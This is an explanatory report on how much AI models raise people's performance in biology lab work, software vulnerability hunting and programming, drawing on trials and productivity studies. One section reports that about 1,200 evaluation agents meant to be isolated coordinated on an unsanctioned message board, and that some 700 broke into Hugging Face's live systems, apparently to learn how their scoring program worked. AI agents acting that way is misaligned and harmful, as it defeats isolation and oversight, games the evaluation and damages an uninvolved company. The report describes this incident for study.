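A benchmark score measures what a model does in a test, but much of the model's effect on the world depends on what people can do with it. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do a task with a model than without it. The evidence on uplift is more limited than the evidence from benchmarks, and it differs a good deal between biology, hacking and programming.

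### A laboratory trial with novices

The largest public trial of uplift in biology found no significant difference between novices who had both AI and the internet and novices who had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could switch between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all with their safety filters off.

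The five tasks simulated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using only harmless materials. Participants received a goal for each task but no method, and had to choose their materials from an inventory. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed it.

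AI looked more useful on narrower measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group got that far.

### What the trial could not detect

Only nine participants finished across both groups, so the main comparison is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect ranges from a completion rate one quarter of the internet group's to one 2.6 times as high. The team had chosen the sample size assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish.

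If AI had doubled the odds of finishing (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%, and a trial of this size would have detected the change only 36% of the time. Even if AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would have missed the change about a quarter of the time.

Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They allowed for differences in skill between participants and assumed that the effects of AI on different tasks are related, so the results of each task help to estimate the others. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the whole core sequence the estimate is 1.32, which would raise a completion rate of 6.6% to about 8.7%. The best guess is therefore a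 modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with no benefit.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the result. Hong and colleagues give the forecasts as 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Both groups did much worse than forecast, so the forecasters had overestimated unaided novices as well as the models.

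### Why expert-level scores did not carry over

A novice with OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, still could not do what a virologist can do, although o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. An account by one of the people who ran the trial cites the 94% result (METR, 2026).

Part of the loss appears before lab work begins. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with AI scored 28% on SecureBio's virology test, about six points above the experts' average, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. The comparison is rough because the novices may have used older models than the ones tested alone. But it suggests that people who could have copied the model's answers often failed to get the right answer from it, or got it and did not trust it.

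Novices struggle to describe a problem as clearly as a test question does, and they are also less likely than experts to notice a bad answer. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told the newspaper that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". This caused the most trouble in the DNA task, where models frequently gave incorrect sequences and materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate.

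Other difficulties had little to do with the models' knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows how to handle equipment. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. In the cell-growing task, people who used AI more did no better than those who used it less.

AI seems to help novices much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, cites a study of eight sets of computer tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. This ratio and the laboratory ratio of 1.4 measure different things, so they don't give the exact size of the gap, but its direction is what would be expected if laboratory work depends more on tacit knowledge.

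### Later models and robotic laboratories

The trial ended in August 2025, and its newest models, GPT‑5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only partway through. The flagship models of late 2026 may make far fewer of the sequence errors that spoiled the DNA task. They can do less to correct participants' clumsy technique, so it is hard to guess how different the results of a repeat trial would be.

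The result is also not a worst case for 2025, because participants had four hours of training in using AI and could not study outside their sessions, while a determined person could practise for months. In other ways the trial was easier than reality, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA work and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project.

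The September review still describes the evidence on laboratory uplift as mixed. According to METR's account, trials lag far behind models because a company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, whereas this trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. The account proposes separate trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks that companies run on every model still predict anything about people. That seems sensible for models behind a company's own filters, which the company can tighten later, but it would not work for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them.

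Robots could do the lab work that a novice would otherwise have to do by hand. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that o4‑mini‑high, one of OpenAI's smaller models, wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. The result matters for comparing tiers because o4‑mini‑high is a cheap model, but a single demonstration does not give a success rate.

A larger project connected GPT‑5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory. Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that the system ran more than 36,000 experiments in six months and cut the cost of making a test protein from $698 to $422 a gram. Ginkgo's staff and OpenAI chose the problem and set the limits, and GPT‑5 designed the details of the experiments. The biggest improvement came when GPT‑5 gained access to the internet and data-analysis tools, but the team improved two of the biological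 ingredients at the same step. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed.

In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, but only 1% saw it doing so in the wet lab, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*. These opinions are weaker evidence than a trial, but they are consistent with the trial's result.

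### Flaws in real software

Results outside the test are easier to find in cybersecurity than in biology, because a model can attack real software without a novice carrying out its instructions. A newly discovered flaw also avoids contamination, since a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had published. The best confirmation that a flaw is real comes from the software's maker, which has no reason to flatter the AI company and has to spend its own time on the repair.

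OpenAI's work on Chrome with GPT‑5.6‑Cyber meets that standard for at least one flaw, which Infosecurity Magazine identifies as CVE‑2026‑15903, a high-severity flaw in V8. OpenAI says its researchers validated the findings and reported them privately to Google, which fixed the flaw. The fix is good evidence that the flaw was real, but not that the model could have done the work without the researchers.

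The claim for GPT‑6 Cyber is much larger and less well documented. PYMNTS reports that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing, but does not say who counted them, whether Mozilla confirmed them or what help the model had from people. Mozilla's Brian Grinstead has vouched for the work of Anthropic's Mythos models on Firefox, but that endorsement does not cover OpenAI's count.

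Even a confirmed count of flaws would be hard to interpret without knowing how many reports the model submitted. If 81 of 90 reports are correct, Mozilla's engineers waste little time, but if only 81 of 900 are correct, they have to reject about ten false alarms for every real flaw. Readers would also need to know how much the search cost and in which programs the model found nothing, though companies have little reason to publicise unsuccessful searches.

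GPT‑5.6‑Cyber and GPT‑6 Cyber are both access versions, so these finds tell a buyer almost nothing about what Terra or Luna could do.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face's live systems. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

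METR investigated separately and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

This is better evidence of ability than success on a simulated network in one important way. Hugging Face was a working company with its own staff and defences, and no test designer had arranged its systems to make an attack possible. The main doubt about AISI's early ranges was whether success there would transfer to a real organisation, and in at least one case something similar did.

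The intrusion is much less useful for measuring ability. It was a single event with hundreds of participants, so it gives no success rate for any model. It also does not show that the agents met OpenAI's definition of Critical. That definition requires hardened targets, and a break-in does not establish how well the target was protected.

ExploitGym and similar benchmarks score each attempt separately, so an agent cannot benefit from what hundreds of others have learned. A developer that adds up those scores could underestimate what a large group of agents can do when they share discoveries. Cheap tiers may benefit most from this sharing, as they may from repeated attempts.

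### Programming at work

Programming has the best data on everyday AI use because software companies record almost every change to their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for review before adding them to the main product.

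Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. This rise also reflects other changes at the company, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then adjusted for the change among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. If an adopter's output rises by 50% while the other developers' output rises by 20%, the estimated effect is 1.5/1.2, a gain of 25%.

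The preferred estimate of He and colleagues is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and most of the rest built up over months of use. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level, although they argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. Developers chose when to adopt AI, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

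The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests, and each reviewer's load doubled. As the company moved much of the reviewing to AI, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some reassurance about quality, though some damage to the code could take longer to appear.

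Monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while output per developer rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Spending per pull request therefore rose about twelvefold.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller figure could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that this difference may help explain an earlier study in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower with AI. Many benchmark tasks are self-contained, so they resemble the newer projects more than a large program that people have maintained for years.

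### From more code to more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, until it reached users. They compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

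| Measure | Level after adoption (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. A company could truthfully report any number in this table as its productivity gain, so readers have good reason to ask what was measured.

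Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which AI output and human effort are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where a value near zero would mean that extra AI output is useless without more human effort. A simplified version with one stage of production and equal weights is

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *Y* is finished output, *A* is the code that AI helps to write and *H* is human work such as review. The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because human work has become the limit.

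The number of users has risen even less. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people need time to discover them. The data exclude software that companies build for themselves, which may account for much of the benefit.

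### What happens to the gap between tiers

Benchmarks have best predicted real results in tasks such as finding software flaws, where a model can do the whole job and success is easy to check. They have been least predictive where a person has to carry out the model's advice. Programming falls in between because models write much more code, as their scores would suggest, but people still have to review it.

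The difference between tiers should shrink wherever human work is the limit. If a small model doubles the amount of code and a flagship quadruples it, the simplified formula gives a 21% rise in finished output with the small model and 25% with the flagship. The customer therefore ships only about 3% more with the flagship, even though it produces twice as much code. A flagship could still be worth its price if its code needed less review, which the example ignores. In an automated attack there may be no human limit, and the full gap between tiers could remain.

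None of these three human studies tests this. Participants in the laboratory trial could use Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, or o3 and o4‑mini, but they chose for themselves, so any difference in results between the models could be due to the people who chose them. Demirer and colleagues compare kinds of tool rather than model tiers. The study by He and colleagues had no record of which model each developer used. When the researchers tried to separate the effects of three Claude releases by date, a made-up release in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

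A fair comparison would assign people to tiers at random, and in biology it would need many more of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. If 9% of novices completed the core sequence with a flagship and 6% did so with a small model, that would be about 1,200 in each group. A difference between 70% and 55% on an easier task, such as growing cells, would need only about 160. A software company could run a comparison more cheaply by giving randomly chosen teams a different tier for several months, then counting releases and review time as well as pull requests.
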